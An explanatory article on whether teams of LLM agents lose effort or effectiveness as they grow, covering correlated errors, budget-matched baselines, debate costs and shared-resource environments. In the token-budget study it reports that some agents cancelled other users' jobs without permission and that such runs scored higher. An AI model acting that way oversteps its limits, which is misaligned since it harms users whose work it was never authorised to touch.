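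| Group | t | ρ | Efficiency with six members |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mapping a crisis | 0.90 | 0.02 | 91% |
| People pulling a rope | 0.55 | 0.12 | 63% |
| People shouting | 0.49 | 0.35 | 36% |
| Agents debating mathematics problems | 0.13 | 0.56 | 26% |
| Agents debating multiple-choice questions | 0.01 | 0.85 | 19% |

On this scale, agents lose far more than people do, but the curves for people measure output, such as force or noise, while those for agents measure how much their answers differ. If a fraction p_v of the agents gives answer v, the effective team size is 2^H, where H = −Σ p_v log₂ p_v. Ten agents split evenly between two answers have an effective size of 2, and ten that all give the same answer have an effective size of 1, even if the answer is right.

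Agents that are usually right therefore look inefficient. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, and five copies had an effective team size of 1.02 after debate. The questions have four options, so the effective team size can't exceed 4, and even thirty agents picking letters at random would be at most 13% efficient.

Efficiency also falls among agents that don't know they have teammates. In the first round, each agent receives only the question and instructions for formatting its answer, so it can't be relying on teammates. For Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice questions, ρ was 0.93 for these separate answers and 0.85 after debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the comparison with people a structural analogy and explicitly do not claim that models reproduce human social loafing.

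### Ten agents with the same blind spots

Redundancy is a better explanation. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra copy adds little information.

Suppose each of N agents is right with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' chances of being right is ρ. The share of agents that are right then has a variance of

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A team of N_eff independent agents would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives

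N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.7, ten agents are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent agents. With ρ = 0.2, they are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6. As the team grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand agents would be worth only about 1.4 independent agents at ρ = 0.7 and 5 at ρ = 0.2. This limit applies even if each agent works as hard as it would alone.

Reading each other's answers can make agents more alike. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B had an effective team size of about 1.8 after debate, compared with about 6 when they revised alone or read messages about unrelated problems. Accuracy was still similar, rising from 10% to 26–28% with either debate or solitary revision.

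If redundancy causes the loss, mixing different models should reduce it. Bertalanič and Fortuna combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents in equal numbers. On the multiple-choice questions, the fitted ρ was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for Qwen alone and 0.62 to 0.71 for the other two. The benefit was less clear on graduate-level science questions, where the mixed team's 0.56 was lower than Qwen's 0.81 but no better than Llama's 0.55, so different models evidently make many of the same errors too.

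Large teams can also fail to use their members' expertise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that agents tend to average expert and non-expert views instead of giving the expert more weight. This averaging increases with team size, and teams that do more of it perform worse. However, it also makes it harder for a hostile member to mislead the team.

### Does a team do better than one agent?

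If extra agents are largely redundant, a team should do little better than one agent given the same resources. Many studies instead compare a team with a single answer from one agent, so the team benefits from its extra attempts. In a study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents scored 71.5% after debating, but a majority vote on their answers before the debate scored 74.7%.

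In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat several separate answers combined. On average, multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that sampled repeatedly or had a matched budget.

Matching budgets matters more as teams grow, because each agent has more messages to read. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds and each reads only its peers' latest messages. The debate then costs as many tokens as

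KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the length of an answer as a fraction of the prompt and answer together. If prompts and answers are equally long, a two-round debate costs as much as 20 separate answers with five agents and 65 with ten. Doubling the team more than triples the cost, even though each agent still writes only two answers.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks. All used GPT-4.1, the same tools and the same step limits for each run of an agent. Only EvoAgent was more accurate overall than the single agent (79.7% against 76.7%), and about two thirds of its net gain came from one benchmark. The other five systems trailed the single agent by 1.7 to 8.8 points.

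The three least accurate systems used a third to a half as many tokens as the single agent. A system's design determines how often it calls the model, so low token use doesn't by itself show collective loafing. Using fewer tokens also doesn't always mean worse work. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools, one of the three, Jarvis, scored 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6% while using fewer tokens. Two other systems also beat the single agent on GAIA, by one and three tasks out of 165. With Qwen3-32B in place of GPT-4.1, none of the six systems beat the single agent there.

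Fu and colleagues examined one system's answers to 371 school mathematics problems. In 36 cases, the first agent contributed a correct answer but the final output was wrong. Only six answers changed from wrong to right.

Such comparisons may use tasks that don't need a team. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) argues that mathematics questions and short coding problems can't reliably show whether a workflow's structure helps, because agents can solve them without coordinating. Building a complete web application offers more work to divide. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 such applications, at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. At medium effort, Sol's team scored 7.3 points higher than a single Sol agent, but the other three differences, from −0.3 to +3.4 points, could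 be due to chance. Raising a single Sol agent to maximum effort improved its score more than using a team did, though it also cost more.

Sometimes each additional agent contributes more than it would alone. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared a directory and had no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k agents matched the success rate of 4k agents working separately, and the advantage grew with k. In another task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents compressed an image classifier to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate attempts and 2,461 for the best human solution.

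These results are consistent with those from debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents have the same evidence and no outside feedback, their messages can't add information about the answer, although the extra computation may still help. Agents that run experiments get new evidence, and one agent's discovery can save the others from repeating its failures. But Park and colleagues found that separate attempts could do better when computing power was limited or when agents had no clear measure of progress.

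### When each agent has its own user

Agents that serve different people may also have conflicting goals. Paliskara and colleagues studied this in four environments where users have no common goal but draw on the same resource. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, four developers want their changes tested and merged before a release, but there isn't enough machine time for everyone. In the third, patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group order or booking.

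Each user in a team has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other. The table compares these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user. It gives results for the first three environments as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
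| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth environment, the coordinator honoured one user's explicit request, such as to order only a side dish, about twice as often as a team did.

Teams working under the token budget also stalled as they grew. The share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 96% of runs with 16 GPT-5.6 Terra agents, no agent acted in the final third. This resembles social loafing more closely than anything in the debate studies. However, teams of different sizes faced different scenarios, so the jobs and budgets changed along with the number of agents.

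An agent that does nothing isn't necessarily saving effort. The jobs start automatically, so its user's jobs keep running unless they are cancelled, and helping the group may require cancelling some of them. In one scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. If no agent cancels any jobs, much of the budget is used on jobs that never finish. Of the factors Paliskara and colleagues examined, token use on unfinished jobs was most closely associated with the lower scores of larger teams. Some agents cancelled other users' jobs without permission, and those runs usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

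Agents may fail to give way because each protects its own user at the group's expense, or because they are willing to compromise but don't manage to arrange it. The coordinator has neither problem, since it serves every user and sees every request, so its better results don't show which problem made the teams do worse.

In the personal-assistant environment, poor coordination clearly accounts for many failures. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but the message was in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. This improvement suggests a coordination problem because reading a message doesn't change whom an agent works for.

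For the software release, teams of Opus 5 agents that were told the release manager's order of priority did about as well as teams that also had a leader. The teams with a leader achieved 97% of the best outcome. This fits both explanations, because the priorities gave agents a common goal as well as information about whose work mattered most.

With the token budget, adding a leader raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, even when the leader could only give advice. This suggests that nobody had been responsible for setting priorities. But the users also told their agents to follow the leader's decisions, which settled any conflict of loyalty too. The leader was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, whereas the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. This difference may partly explain why some teams outperformed the coordinator.

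A team of agents working for one user would help separate the two explanations, because if it still did worse than a single agent, divided loyalties couldn't be the reason. Paliskara and colleagues didn't include such a team, but *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents with a shared goal do much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. Poor coordination can therefore lower performance even when loyalties aren't divided.

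### How could an experiment detect reduced effort?

To answer this, an experiment would have to measure what each agent does while holding its ability and its overlap with other agents fixed. Token counts are a poor measure of effort. In Vals AI's most expensive teams, Opus 5.5's sub-agents read about four times as many stored tokens per application as a single agent did, largely because every call to the model sent the same material again. The share of useful actions that Shu and colleagues measured is also a poor measure, because it falls whenever a team fails its task.

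A better design would borrow from Latane and colleagues' shouting experiment, in which people shouted alone but believed that others were shouting with them. Researchers would give an agent 40 records to check for errors. They would tell it that it was working alone or alongside 3, 15 or 31 others, each with a different set of records, and would choose the number at random. They would then log how many records the agent opened and how many planted errors it found.

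Every condition would use the same model, the same records and a prompt of the same length, so a difference in ability couldn't explain a drop in the number of records opened. Redundancy couldn't explain it either, because every prompt would include a statement that nobody else would check these records. The model would also have no messages to read and no work to combine, so the drop couldn't come from the effort of coordinating.

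A further control would include an equally large number in the prompt that is unrelated to the work, such as 31 other offices in the building. If the agent opened fewer records in that condition too, the drop would be due to the prompt's wording rather than the presence of teammates.
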